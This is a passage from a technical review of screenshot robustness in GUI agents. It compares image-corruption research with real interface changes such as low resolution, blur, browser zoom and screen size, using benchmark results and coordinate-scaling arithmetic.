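The information argument for transfer is weaker for redrawn screenshots because the data-processing inequality covers only changes computed from the original screenshot *S*. The browser does not compute the redrawn screenshot *S′* from *S*, so *I(Y; S′)* can be larger or smaller than *I(Y; S)*. For example, zooming in to 150% can make a tiny, illegible label legible, which blurring or fading the screenshot could not do.

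The correct place to click can also change. Blur leaves the target's box *B(y)* where it was, but after the browser redraws the page, the predicted point has to fall inside a new box, *B′(y)*. A model that had learned that "Save" usually sits near the bottom right, and made little use of the picture, would look extremely robust to blur but would miss after a change of zoom. Wang and colleagues report errors of this sort, in which models clicked whatever now occupied the target's old position on a page at 70% zoom. Among such models, a ranking by resistance to blur could be the reverse of the ranking by resistance to zoom.

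Wang and colleagues altered the page to test changes that users actually meet, such as zoom, font preferences, redesigns and dark mode, and to trace each failure to a particular change. They took the method, called domain randomisation, from robotics, where engineers vary textures, lighting and colours in a simulator so that a robot does not learn to depend on one appearance. They compare training an agent on fixed screenshots to training a robot in a simulator that always looks the same.

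The researchers used saved web pages as something like a simulator for interfaces. The "style" version of a page loads a new stylesheet, drawn from a list of design fashions, and shuffles the order of elements. The small-text version cuts font sizes by a fifth, though never below 11 pixels, and loosens the page's limits on overflowing text. A filter on finished screenshots could not produce either version. The researchers checked all 390 test steps by hand and kept only those for which, in every version, the box was correct, the page looked reasonably realistic and the instruction still referred to one element.

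The style version changes both appearance and order, so an error on it could come from either. None of the versions is specifically a dark theme, although dark mode was one of the motivating examples.

### Changes that no corruption imitates

Every list of corruptions omits many of the ways an interface can change. A redesign may move "Save" from the bottom of the page to the top, a narrow window may collapse the sidebar into a menu behind an icon, and an update may replace the gear icon with the word "Preferences". In each case the agent gets a clear image of a page it does not expect. Elastic distortion is perhaps the closest corruption in ImageNet-C to a layout change, but it leaves every object roughly where it was.

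Two people can also see different versions of the same app because of what they have saved, chosen or installed. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026), a study of agents on personalised mobile interfaces, argues that robustness research has focused on artificial or temporary changes and largely neglected these lasting differences between users.

The design of the agent around the model also matters. Wu and colleagues compared seven agents under interface noise, and their results suggest that choosing a coordinate directly may make an agent less sensitive to changes in an element's look or position than identifying the element first. Agents that also read the page's code or text can fail too, because the code, the picture and the chosen target can stop matching when the layout changes. Wu and colleagues call these patterns exploratory because the seven agents differ in platform, input and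 way of acting all at once. Still, a corruption score measures only the vision-language model, so it can't reflect any of these differences.

### Studies that found a link

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) disputed the conclusion that Taori and colleagues drew from photographs. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs: larger models, attention layers, varied augmentation and pretraining on more data. They also assembled ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Combining two kinds of augmentation lowered a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary photographs of the same classes barely changed.

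Taori and colleagues confirmed the ImageNet-R result with their own measure, finding 11.2 points of effective robustness for the same combination. The two teams disagree about how much this proves, because the method that works on renditions does almost nothing on ImageNetV2.

Hendrycks and colleagues also reported cases where robustness methods helped little. A shop-front classifier trained on North American street images had an error rate of 27.2% in North America and 56.7% in France, and the best augmentation lowered the French rate only to 55.4%. On a set of clothing photographs, the mean average precision of a ResNet-50 fell from 77.6 on familiar images to 39.4 when the garments were small in the picture, and none of the eight methods they tried raised the small-garment score above 40.0. A smaller garment or a foreign shop front arguably resembles a zoomed or redesigned page more than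 a blurry photograph does.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) provide more recent support in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They studied segmentation models, which label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They report a substantial link between the models' scores on artificially corrupted street photographs and their scores on real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain and snow. Laugros and colleagues also report a substantial link between the accuracy that classifiers lose on corruptions and the accuracy they lose on five natural test sets.

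| Study | What it compares | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | Effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNetV2 | 0.24 |
| Laugros and colleagues | Accuracy lost on ImageNet-C and on natural test sets, averaged over five sets | 0.70 |
| Laugros and colleagues | The same, with 18 corruptions spread evenly over the six groups | 0.75 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Average score on 15 corruptions and score in real bad conditions | 0.76 |
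| Agnihotri and colleagues | Artificial snow and real snow | 0.87 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Artificial fog and real fog | 0.35 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Artificial brightness and real night | 0.27 |

Much of the gap between the first row and the next three probably comes from the measure. Agnihotri and colleagues correlate raw scores, so a generally better model will tend to score higher on both. Laugros and colleagues use losses and report that their models had similar clean accuracies, but those models range from a ResNet-18 to a far larger network trained on much more data. For ImageNetV2 alone, they find a correlation of 0.86 with ImageNet-C, while Taori and colleagues find 0.24. The two teams tested different models, so the measure may not explain all of that difference.

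The lower rows are more useful for thinking about screens. Artificial fog predicted results in real fog poorly, and artificial frost did better (0.68). Evidently, a corruption may not predict results in a real condition just because they share a name, even in street photographs. Inverted screenshots may predict results in dark themes no better than artificial fog predicted results in real fog.

### A narrower claim about lost information

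An intermediate position is that corruption findings carry over only where a change to the screen removes information the model needs. On this view, the case for transfer holds for lost detail but not for unfamiliar images.

On this view, shrinking a 4K screenshot to fit a pixel budget should act much like downsampling a photograph, because both irreversibly merge neighbouring pixels. A dark theme with sharp, high-contrast text removes no detail, so results on photographs give no reason to expect either a large or a small drop in performance. Zooming out to 70% gives each letter fewer pixels, which corruption research covers, but it also moves everything, which that research does not cover.

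The information the model needs from a screenshot also depends on the instruction. Blur that wipes out a small menu label can leave a large "Save" button easy to find, so the same blur may matter for one click but not another.

Nobody seems to have defended this view for interfaces. The closest published argument comes from Mintun and colleagues, who suggest why Taori's team and Hendrycks's team reached conflicting conclusions. They propose that results should carry over when the artificial change and the real one affect a classifier's features in similar ways, and that the two teams may have used changes that differ in this respect.

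The similarity and information accounts usually make the same prediction, but they differ on inversion. Inverting a screenshot is the same operation as inverting a photograph, so the similarity account gives some reason to expect the ten-point loss on MMBench to reappear on screens. The information account gives no reason to expect that loss, because inversion destroys no information.

Zoom can be tested more directly by displaying a page at 70% zoom and capturing it at a higher pixel density, so that each letter has as many pixels as it had at full size, provided the larger image still fits the model's pixel budget. If accuracy recovers, the zoomed page had too little detail for the model, and findings about downsampled photographs are relevant. If accuracy stays low, the cause is the page's changed layout, which research on corrupted photographs doesn't address.

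## Blur and low resolution

Findings from photos are most likely to carry over to screenshots for blur and downscaling, because both remove fine detail from any image. Low resolution does cause large performance losses on screenshots, and their size depends mostly on how many pixels the model receives. Most current models accept at least twenty times as many pixels as the smallest setting in the first test on screenshots.

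### How fine detail disappears

A small menu label may contain black strokes one pixel wide, separated by white gaps of the same width, as in the letter "m". A blur that averages each pixel with the ones on its left and right turns every stroke light grey, since it has two white neighbours, and every gap dark grey. Shrinking the label to half its width averages each stroke with a gap and leaves an even mid-grey. A button 60 pixels wide keeps its shape in both cases, because only the pixels near its edges change.

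For Gaussian blur, the usual kind, the loss has a simple formula. If a pattern repeats every *p* pixels and the blur has a standard deviation of σ pixels, the share of the pattern's contrast that survives is

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/p^2}$$

A Gaussian blur with σ = 1 pixel leaves less than 1% of the contrast in strokes that repeat every 2 pixels, but 87% in a pattern that repeats every 12 pixels. An image shrunk to a fraction *r* of its original width and height cannot show a pattern that repeats more often than every 2/*r* original pixels.

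Small text is near these limits even before it is blurred or downscaled. In 12-pixel type, a lower-case "e" is about 6 pixels tall and has three horizontal strokes, so the strokes repeat every two or three pixels. After they merge, a reader may still recognise a word from its length and outline, but can't confidently tell "Import" from "Export".

### Pixel budgets and the height of text

If a model accepts at most *B* pixels and the screenshot measures *W* × *H*, shrinking reduces the width and height to the fraction

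$$r = \min\left(1, \sqrt{\frac{B}{W H}}\right)$$

Zhao and colleagues list the smallest pixel budget they tested as "256x784 pixels (equivalent to SeeClick)". SeeClick is an early grounding model. The figure is almost certainly a total pixel count, not an image's dimensions. The other two models in the study build on Qwen2-VL, which processes images in squares of 28×28 pixels, as *GUI-Actor* (2025) describes. Each square contains 784 pixels, so 256 squares contain 200,704. That total equals 448×448, the input size of the model underneath SeeClick.

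A 1920×1080 screenshot has 2,073,600 pixels, so *r* = √(200,704 / 2,073,600) = 0.311. The screenshot shrinks to about 597×336, and text 12 pixels high becomes 3.7 pixels high. One token then covers a square about 90 pixels wide on the original screen, which is large enough to contain several toolbar icons.

Few current models are that restricted. *GlassGround* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the image settings of thirteen recent models. At the other extreme, *GUI-Lens* (2026) includes a general-purpose model that receives each screenshot at about 0.65 million pixels. The table shows the arithmetic for these settings.

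| Limit | Example | 12-pixel text on a 1920×1080 screen | 12-pixel text on a 4K screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,704 pixels | The low-resolution test by Zhao and colleagues | 3.7 pixels | 1.9 pixels |
| 0.65 million pixels | One model in *GUI-Lens* | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| Long side of 1,568 pixels | Jev 1.14, a fast commercial model | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| Long side of 2,576 pixels | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12 | 8.1 |
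| 4.19 million pixels | MAI-UI-8B, a model specialised for interfaces | 12 | 8.5 |
| 4.80 million pixels | Qwen3.8-27B | 12 | 9.1 |
| 10.04 million pixels | GUI-Owl-1.5, also specialised for interfaces | 12 | 12 |

The 4K column is a hard case, since most people with such a screen set their software to draw text larger.

### Three grounding models at low resolution

Zhao and colleagues tested SeeClick, OS-Atlas-Base-7B and UGround-V1-7B, all with roughly 7 billion parameters, on ScreenSpot-v2. ScreenSpot-v2 is a standard grounding test with 1,269 tasks, according to *GUI-Libra* (2026), and most of its screenshots are smaller than 2560×1440. They come from phones, desktop programs and websites, and each target is either text or a control such as an icon.

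Of the four kinds of noise tested, Gaussian blur did the most harm, lowering OS-Atlas's score by 5.27%. The paper doesn't state how strong the blur was, or whether the drop is in percentage points or relative to the original score.

In a separate test, they lowered the pixel budget in steps, and both OS-Atlas and UGround got worse as it fell. The table gives the percentage of correct clicks at high resolution and at the lowest budget. They tested SeeClick only at the lowest budget.

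| Target | OS-Atlas, high | OS-Atlas, low | UGround, high | UGround, low | SeeClick, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, text | 94.1 | 72.4 | 96.2 | 94.5 | 78.6 |
| Phone, icons | 73.0 | 41.2 | 83.9 | 70.1 | 48.8 |
| Desktop, text | 92.8 | 48.5 | 94.9 | 85.1 | 73.2 |
| Desktop, icons | 66.4 | 26.4 | 75.7 | 55.0 | 29.3 |
| Web, text | 89.3 | 43.2 | 91.9 | 65.8 | 59.8 |
| Web, icons | 78.3 | 37.4 | 78.3 | 50.7 | 22.7 |
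| All | 82.33 | 44.85 | 86.81 | 70.20 | 52.07 |

At low resolution, OS-Atlas lost 37 points and UGround lost 17, several times more than they lost to any noise. The low-resolution setting discarded about 90% of the pixels of a 1920×1080 screenshot, and a blur strong enough to remove as much detail would probably have done similar harm, so these results don't show that low resolution is inherently worse than blur.

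At the lowest budget, all three models received the same number of pixels, yet their scores ranged from 45% for OS-Atlas to 70% for UGround. Missing detail therefore cannot explain most of OS-Atlas's failures. Even SeeClick, by far the oldest design, beat OS-Atlas. SeeClick always works at this image size, whereas OS-Atlas was trained on larger images, so some of OS-Atlas's drop may come from the unfamiliar scale.

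### Text and icons

Clicking accuracy did not fall more for text than for icons, although from the arithmetic we would expect small text to suffer most. Averaged over phones, desktops and websites, OS-Atlas lost about 37 points on each, while UGround lost 13 on text and 21 on icons.

To click on a label, a model only has to match it to the instruction, and a blurred word still has a length, a first letter and a place in the menu to help identify it. A 32-pixel icon shrunk to 10 pixels may be a grey blob with nothing else to identify it. *DiMo-GUI* (2025) adds that models rely on text when they can, and tend to click on words related to the instruction instead of the correct icon.

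UGround lost 2 points on phone text and 26 on web text. Zhao and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to simpler phone interfaces, but pixel density probably matters too. An iPhone 14 Pro, with a screen of 1179×2556 pixels, draws 12-point text 36 pixels high. At the lowest budget, that text would still be about 9 pixels high, while 12-pixel desktop text would be less than 4.

Newer models have largely closed the gap between text and icons on easy screens. *ScaleDiag* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B hits 97.6% of text targets and 92.8% of icons on ScreenSpot-v2. ScreenSpot-Pro is a harder test that uses professional software on screens of up to 5120×2880. On it, the same model hits 82.4% of text targets but only 50.2% of icons, and an older model, Qwen3-VL-8B, hits 69.8% of text targets and 20.0% of icons.

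### Missing detail or small targets

A model may miss a small target because the image no longer contains the detail needed to identify it, or because the model handles small targets badly even when that detail is present. Only the first case fits the argument about lost information. Developers can fix the second by enlarging the same pixels.

Liu and colleagues gave models only an enlarged crop around the correct target. This corrected 24.1% of the errors the models had made on the full screen and made 1.3% of their correct answers wrong. Modest enlargement was enough, as the target in the typical corrected case filled 0.32% of the cropped view, equivalent to a square about 81 pixels wide on a 1920×1080 image. Cropping too tightly made results worse because it removed neighbouring elements that help to identify the target. The experiment relied on knowing where the target was, so it gives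 an upper limit on what an agent could gain. The results also don't show whether the gains came from recovered detail or reduced clutter.

*GlassGround* tests models on 3,250 tasks that use phone screenshots. When the researchers shrank each screenshot and placed it on a grey background, the average accuracy of ten open models fell from 94.8% to 85.4%. Accuracy rose to 92.2% when the models were then shown an enlarged crop around their first guess.

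Four of the ten models accept up to 10.04 million pixels and received every image at full size the first time. The enlarged crop therefore gave them no new detail, yet it recovered roughly two thirds of what each had lost through shrinking. Some of this recovery may come from having a second attempt, since the study doesn't report second looks at the original screenshots. Even so, a good part of the loss must have come from how the models handle small targets.

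When a screenshot loses detail because of the model's pixel limit, a crop from the original restores it. In *GUI-Lens*, a model limited to 0.65 million pixels clicked correctly on 7.5% of examples with the whole screenshot and 69.5% with enlarged crops. The method also gives the model the coordinates of nearby text and components, so resolution doesn't account for all of the improvement. Anthropic's zoom action for agents also relies on cropping at higher resolution.

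### Reading the exact words

Low resolution harms tasks that require reading text exactly, such as copying an invoice number or picking out the right row in a table, much more than it harms clicking on labels.

*Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 1,200 images and questions from existing tests, covering six broad abilities. Each image was resized to twelve sizes, from 112 to 1,344 pixels on its longer side. Accuracy at recognising a scene or the style of a picture hardly changed with resolution. Accuracy at reading text rose steeply with resolution and then levelled off, and on some tasks it was close to zero at the smallest size.

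The curves differ most between scene understanding, where a model answers general questions about what a picture shows, and key information extraction, where it copies particular items from a document. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Longer side in pixels | GPT-4o, scenes | GPT-4o, extraction | Kimi-VL, scenes | Kimi-VL, extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 83.0 | 1.6 | 75.0 | 1.2 |
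| 224 | 81.0 | 18.7 | 79.0 | 20.1 |
| 448 | 77.0 | 45.7 | 84.0 | 55.4 |
| 672 | 79.0 | 55.7 | 84.0 | 68.6 |
| 896 | 80.0 | 69.1 | 85.0 | 73.8 |
| 1,344 | 80.0 | 71.0 | 82.0 | 76.6 |

Smaller images also produce fewer tokens, which might have hurt the models regardless of detail. To test this, Li and colleagues padded small images with blank space, which adds tokens but no information. With Qwen2.5-VL and 448-pixel images, padding changed accuracy by at most about 2 points. Enlarging the images to 896 pixels with software that invents plausible detail raised accuracy from 53.2% to 55.8%, less than half of the way to the 59.8% the model reached on real images of that size. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from lost detail.

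Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, tested other kinds of damage on questions that require a model to read text (optical character recognition, or OCR) and then reason about it. They first tried 18 corruptions on 100 questions with six models, including GPT-5.2 and four Qwen models. They set every corruption to the same four levels of strength, using a measure of how different two images look that is computed from a neural network's features. This makes the corruptions easier to compare than in most photo benchmarks.

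| Corruption | Average share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Pixelation | 46.1% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 44.5% |
| Elastic distortion | 31.0% |
| Motion blur | 29.2% |
| Defocus blur | 26.9% |
| Zoom blur | 23.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 11.9% |
| Darkening | 5.8% |
| Reduced contrast | 4.4% |
| Frost | 2.0% |

This order matches the first prediction for transfer, with loss of detail at the top and mild changes of tone near the bottom. The third prediction, that more damage does more harm, holds less consistently. Depending on the corruption, accuracy rose in 2 to 8 of the 18 steps from one severity to the next, although with only 100 questions many of these reversals could be due to chance.

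The team dropped pixelation from the full benchmark because it made the text unreadable. They tested 18 systems on 812 questions, applying frosted-glass blur, motion blur, elastic distortion, snow and a "colour shift", each at three severities. The colour shift moves the red, green and blue channels of the image 3 to 5 pixels apart and leaves coloured fringes around every letter, so despite its name it is closer to a blur than to a new colour theme.

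Most systems kept more than 90% of their clean accuracy on average, but often much less in the worst of the fifteen conditions. On documents, receipts, signs and similar material (482 questions), systems kept an average of 82.6% of their clean accuracy in the worst condition. On charts, tables and geometry diagrams (330 questions), they kept 67.6%. GPT-5.2 kept 80% on the first group and 72% on the second. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had the highest clean accuracy on the second group, 78.2%, but kept only 62% of it in the worst condition.

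Only 30 of the 812 images are screenshots, and the paper gives no separate score for them. But many screens are more like tables than letters, because the meaning of a switch or number depends on the label in its row. If that similarity matters, screens belong in the more fragile group.

### Screens and photographs at equal severity

*Res-Bench* offers the most direct comparison because it tests the same models with the same resizing on both kinds of content. Reducing the longer side from 1,344 to 448 pixels leaves an image at a third of its original width and height, close to the 31% in the test by Zhao and colleagues. GPT-4o lost 25 points on extraction and 3 on scenes, while Kimi-VL lost 21 points on extraction and gained 2 on scenes. Dense small text is therefore more fragile than ordinary picture content when images are shrunk.

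Comparisons between studies also suggest that low resolution hurts clicking on screenshots more than answering questions about pictures. Saxena and colleagues shrank images to 15% of their size, and their models lost about 7 points on multiple-choice questions about pictures. Zhao and colleagues shrank a typical desktop screenshot less, to 31%, but their two models lost 17 and 37 points on clicks. The models in the two studies are a generation apart, so the exact ratio between the losses means little.

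The most damaging type of corruption also depends on the image's content. On photographs, elastic distortion reduced accuracy at least twice as much as pixelation in every model family that Saxena and colleagues tested. On text images in the OCR trial, pixelation reduced accuracy 1.5 times as much as elastic distortion. Different severity settings may explain part of this reversal, but text should be more sensitive to pixelation, which erases strokes, than to a gentle warp, which only bends them.

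Screenshots and photographs also differ in target size. *RankGround* (2026) reports that interface elements often occupy only a few pixels after resizing, and that their sizes differ sharply from those of objects in RefCOCO, a photograph dataset for locating objects from descriptions.

Photographs may seem robust partly because of the questions asked about them. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that photo benchmarks contain many items whose answers barely change under any corruption, because the items are visually simple or the wording gives the answer away. Removing these items would make photographs look more fragile, but current photo benchmarks still underestimate how much an agent loses when small text and icons lose detail.

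### Where agents meet blur

There seem to be no published figures on how often agents work with blurred screenshots, but blur does occur. Some older programs cannot redraw themselves at a higher display scale, so the operating system enlarges an image of the window, which blurs the text. Scanned documents and shared video can also be blurry on an otherwise sharp screen.

A remote desktop sends the screen as compressed video, which may smear small coloured text, especially while something is moving. This affects an agent only if it takes its screenshot on the receiving computer, because a program that captures the screen on the remote machine gets the picture before compression. Even then, mild degradation may have little effect over a whole task, since blurring and greying the page had almost no effect in RealGUINoise.

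The model's own resizing almost certainly causes lost detail more often, since it may happen on an ordinary laptop screen when a developer picks a small model or a cheap image setting.

Screens suffer the full range of photographic damage only when they are photographed. *GlassGround* studies assistants on smart glasses, which see a phone only through a camera. The researchers displayed each screenshot on a phone and photographed it with four headsets in four kinds of light. The ten open models averaged 48.5% on these photographs, against 94.8% on the original screenshots. Pasting the clean screenshot into the same scene at the same size and angle lowered the average by 17 points. The camera's effect on the screen's contents caused the other 29 points of the loss. This effect was about 35 points for targets 20 pixels wide but 8 points for targets 200 pixels wide.

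Results varied widely with the device and lighting. The open models averaged 82.5% with the Quest 3 headset under indoor lamps and 5.6% with the first-generation Aria glasses in direct sun. Performance on clean screenshots was a poor predictor of performance on photographs. Qwen3.8-27B was the worst of the ten open models on clean screenshots and the best on photographs. The open models managed about 20% on the Aria glasses indoors, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 59% with the lights off and 66% with them on, so the photographs evidently still contained enough detail for most of those clicks.

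## Browser zoom, font size and screen size

When a user zooms out, enlarges the text or plugs in a different monitor, the software redraws the screen. Research on corrupted photographs is relevant to the change in how many pixels each letter and icon has, but not to their new positions or to how a model's coordinates are converted into clicks.

### What each setting changes

On a 1920×1080 screen, a settings page might have a "Save" button 980 pixels down at 100% browser zoom. At 70% the button moves up to about 686 pixels. At 125% it moves down to 1,225 pixels, below the bottom edge of the screen, so the agent has to scroll before it can click.

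| Change | Size of text and icons in pixels | What moves | How much fits on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser zoom at 70% | 70% of normal | Everything on the page | About twice as much |
| Browser zoom at 150% | 150% of normal | Everything on the page | 44% as much |
| Larger font only | Text grows, icons don't | Whatever comes after the text | Somewhat less |
| A 1280×720 screen instead of 1920×1080 | Unchanged | Whatever follows the window's width or edges | 44% as much |
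| Shrinking a finished screenshot to half size | 50% of normal | Nothing, relative to the rest of the picture | The same |

The figures for zoom assume that the page keeps its layout, but zooming often changes it. In a 1920-pixel window, a browser lays out the page as if the window were about 2,743 pixels wide at 70% zoom and 960 pixels wide at 200%. Lines of text break in new places, and many websites switch to a tablet or phone layout when the window is narrow. Larger fonts also shift the layout, though less, such as when a label wraps onto a second line and pushes down everything below it.

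Using a smaller screen has almost the opposite effect of shrinking a screenshot. A 32-pixel icon on a 1280×720 screen is still 32 pixels wide and fills more of the image than it would on a larger screen, but the agent sees less of the page at a time.

### From the model's coordinate to the click

If a program shrinks a screenshot from *W* × *H* to *w* × *h* pixels before sending it, the model's answer (*x*, *y*) refers to the small image. The program has to click at

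$$\left(x\cdot\frac{W}{w},\; y\cdot\frac{H}{h}\right)$$

A program that omits this step puts every click too close to the top-left corner.

*WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a web agent that came second in the WebRetriever Challenge 2026, a contest in finding information on live websites. Han built the agent on template code that treated the model's coordinates as positions on the full 1920×1080 screen. But the service that ran the model, Claude Opus 4.6, first shrank each screenshot to about 1440×810. On the film site IMDb, the model returned (287, 400) for the option "Movie", which was correct for the smaller image. On the real screen the option was at about (383, 533), so the program's click at (285, 396) missed it by more than 160 pixels.

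Han noticed that none of 1,312 clicks had landed to the right of *x* = 1440 or below *y* = 810. A test image with six markers confirmed that the coordinates were too small by a factor of about 4/3. Han then had the program shrink the screenshots itself and scale the agent's coordinates back up. The agent had missed three targets by 122 to 189 pixels, and its clicks now landed within 1 to 5 pixels of them. On 24 tasks, successes rose from 8 to 20. The new version also included other changes, but Han attributes most of the gain to the corrected coordinates.

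Testing the broken agent on a 1280×720 screen and then on a 1920×1080 screen would have shown a large drop in performance at the higher resolution, which a tester might have blamed on the model's vision. The pattern of misses distinguishes the two causes. With this mapping error, clicks always land too close to the top-left corner, by 100 pixels for a target 400 pixels from the corner and by 400 pixels for a target 1,600 pixels away. Poor vision should scatter clicks in all directions.

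Anthropic lists clicks that consistently miss in one direction as a sign that coordinates are not being scaled. It also warns that screenshots on Macs with Retina displays have twice as many pixels in each direction as the coordinate system for clicks. In Google's documented setup for Gemini, the model returns normalised coordinates, which are positions relative to the image's size, and the developer's program scales them to the window. Shrinking the image does not affect this scaling, but the program still needs the window's true size. Changing the display scale can therefore break an agent whose program assumes a fixed ratio between screenshot pixels and click coordinates, even when the new screenshots are clear.

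### Recommended screenshot sizes

Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) recommends starting with 1280×720 for the Claude 4.6 models and 1920×1080 for Opus 4.7, which accepts larger images. It advises against resolutions below 960×540 and against sending 4K screenshots without downscaling them. Anthropic's current documentation for the computer-use tool is more conservative. It recommends 1024×768 or 1280×720 for desktop tasks and 1280×800 or 1366×768 for websites, and advises against resolutions above 1920×1080.

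These sizes are easy to follow when the agent runs on a virtual machine, because the developer can set the display to 1280×720 and avoid shrinking screenshots. On a user's own 4K monitor, the program has to shrink the screenshot, and a 16-pixel checkbox becomes about 5 pixels wide at 1280×720. Anthropic reports that clicks on buttons, input fields and ordinary menu items are reliable at all the recommended sizes, but that accuracy falls for checkboxes, small switches and system-tray icons.

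### AgentHijack's resolution change

AgentHijack (Sun and colleagues, ICML 2026) includes nine disturbances, but only one, "resolution change", concerns screen size. Sun and colleagues intend it as a stand-in for different hardware and settings. They ran agents on the 369 tasks of OSWorld, a standard set of desktop jobs on a Linux virtual machine. The agents received only screenshots, and their score was the average success over all tasks. For the resolution change, the benchmark's code resizes each finished 1920×1080 screenshot to 960×540 without changing the desktop itself.

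| Model | Success, unchanged (%) | Success, half-size screenshots (%) | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.21 | 11.69 | 52% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 22.38 | 14.32 | 36% |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 16.20 | 10.03 | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 10.99 | 6.38 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11 | 6.98 | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 5.38 | 4.82 | 10% |
| GLM-4.5V | 4.24 | 3.68 | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.23 | 2.54 | 40% |
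| Llama 3.2 90B | 3.97 | 1.64 | 59% |

The lower rows of the table mean little. For example, GPT-4o's loss of 0.56 points is about two tasks. The four agents that completed at least a tenth of the tasks lost between 36% and 52% of their successes. Smaller screenshots reduced UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success rate nearly as much as a pop-up window (to 10.28%) or a locked screen (to 10.48%), and much more than fifty red stars drawn on the screenshots (to 23.31%). Success fell further as the researchers shrank the screenshots from 75% of their original width and height to 25%.

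The screenshots are shrunk but the screen is never redrawn, so this test, like the downscaling tests on single clicks, is evidence about lost detail rather than about a new monitor. On a real 960×540 screen, the icons would keep their pixels, but only a quarter as much would fit. Some of the drop in success could also come from a mapping error. Sun and colleagues show an agent whose clicks miss their targets on the half-size images, and their published procedure for this condition includes only the resizing step. If the program didn't double the coordinates afterwards, each click would land halfway between its target and the top-left corner. The agents probably would not have kept half or more of their successes in that case, so the mapping must have worked at least in part.

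### How GUI-Perturbed tests zoom

GUI-Perturbed redraws the page, so it better tests what users do. Wang and colleagues took 390 single steps from recorded web tasks and rendered each page in four versions: the original, a restyled one, one at 70% zoom and one with smaller text. For each step they wrote a direct instruction, which names the target ("Click on 'Submit' button"), and a relational instruction, which locates it relative to its nearest clickable neighbour ("Click on the button above 'Email'").

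They tested three models with about 7 billion parameters each. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a general model, and the other two descend from it. UI-TARS-1.5-7B had further training on interfaces, and GTA1-7B had yet more, with rewards for correct clicks. Because the three share an architecture and starting weights, differences between them come from their later training. Each model answered every item both with and without first writing out some reasoning. For each altered version, that makes four comparisons with the original pages per model, or twelve in all.

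The table gives accuracy in percent and losses in percentage points, averaged over the runs with and without reasoning. A negative loss means that accuracy rose.

| Model and instruction | Original | 70% zoom | Loss from zoom | Loss from restyling | Loss from smaller text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1, direct | 92.8 | 89.2 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| GTA1, relational | 65.8 | 57.8 | 7.9 | −0.3 | 1.8 |
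| UI-TARS-1.5, direct | 91.0 | 84.9 | 6.2 | 2.4 | −0.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5, relational | 35.0 | 29.6 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, direct | 86.9 | 83.6 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, relational | 45.0 | 40.1 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 2.8 |

Zooming out lowered every model's accuracy with both kinds of instruction. It raised UI-TARS-1.5's error rate on direct instructions from 9.0% to 15.1%, an increase that would matter for an agent that makes twenty clicks per task, because each click is another chance to fail.

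The wording of the instruction affected scores far more than the look of the page. Relational instructions lowered scores by 27 to 56 points on the original pages. UI-TARS-1.5 had the largest drop. Its extra training had improved it on direct instructions, but it did worse on relational ones than the general model it was built on. Image-corruption benchmarks alter the image but not the question, so they would miss this weakness.

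### Broken and repaired clicks

Each altered version yields 12 × 390 = 4,680 pairs of answers across the twelve comparisons. Each pair contains one answer on the original page and one on the altered page.

| Version | Hits that became misses | Misses that became hits | Flip rate | Net loss in points | Significant comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 | 9 of 12 |
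| Restyled | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 | 1 of 12 |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | 0.7 | 0 of 12 |

Restyling switched almost as many answers between right and wrong as zoom did. But zoom made two correct clicks wrong for every wrong click it corrected, while restyling did both about equally often.

McNemar's test, which Wang and colleagues used to decide which losses were significant, works on exactly these counts. Call the number of broken clicks *b* and the number of repaired clicks *c*. Pairs whose result stayed the same carry no information about the direction of the change, so the test leaves them out. If the altered page were no harder than the original, a flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, and *b* and *c* would differ only by chance. The test statistic is

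$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. (With fewer than 25 flips, Wang and colleagues used an exact calculation instead.) An average zoom comparison had about 40 broken clicks and 20 repaired ones, which gives 6.2. An average restyling comparison had about 31 and 27, which gives 0.25.

Twelve tests at the 5% level should produce about 0.6 significant results by chance, so the single one for restyling means little. But the lack of significance doesn't prove that restyling is harmless, because 390 pairs are too few to detect a one-point loss. The pooled counts of 378 and 320 would give a statistic of 4.7, just past the threshold, if all 4,680 pairs were independent, but they aren't, because the same 390 steps recur twelve times.

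For someone who relies on an agent, answers that flip between right and wrong may matter more than average accuracy. Restyling turned about 8% of all answers from hits into misses, so a routine that worked before a redesign can fail after it, even if the agent is just as accurate overall. Some of these flips probably have nothing to do with the page, since a model's output may vary a little from run to run, and even the smaller text, which barely changed accuracy, flipped a tenth of the answers. Running the original pages twice would show how many answers flip when the page stays the same.

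### Memorised positions or smaller targets

Wang and colleagues argue that the zoom result occurs because models memorize where elements tend to be at one scale, and zooming moves those elements. Their evidence is the clicks mentioned earlier, which landed on whatever had moved into the target's old position. They found these clicks by examining individual failures and do not report how common they were.

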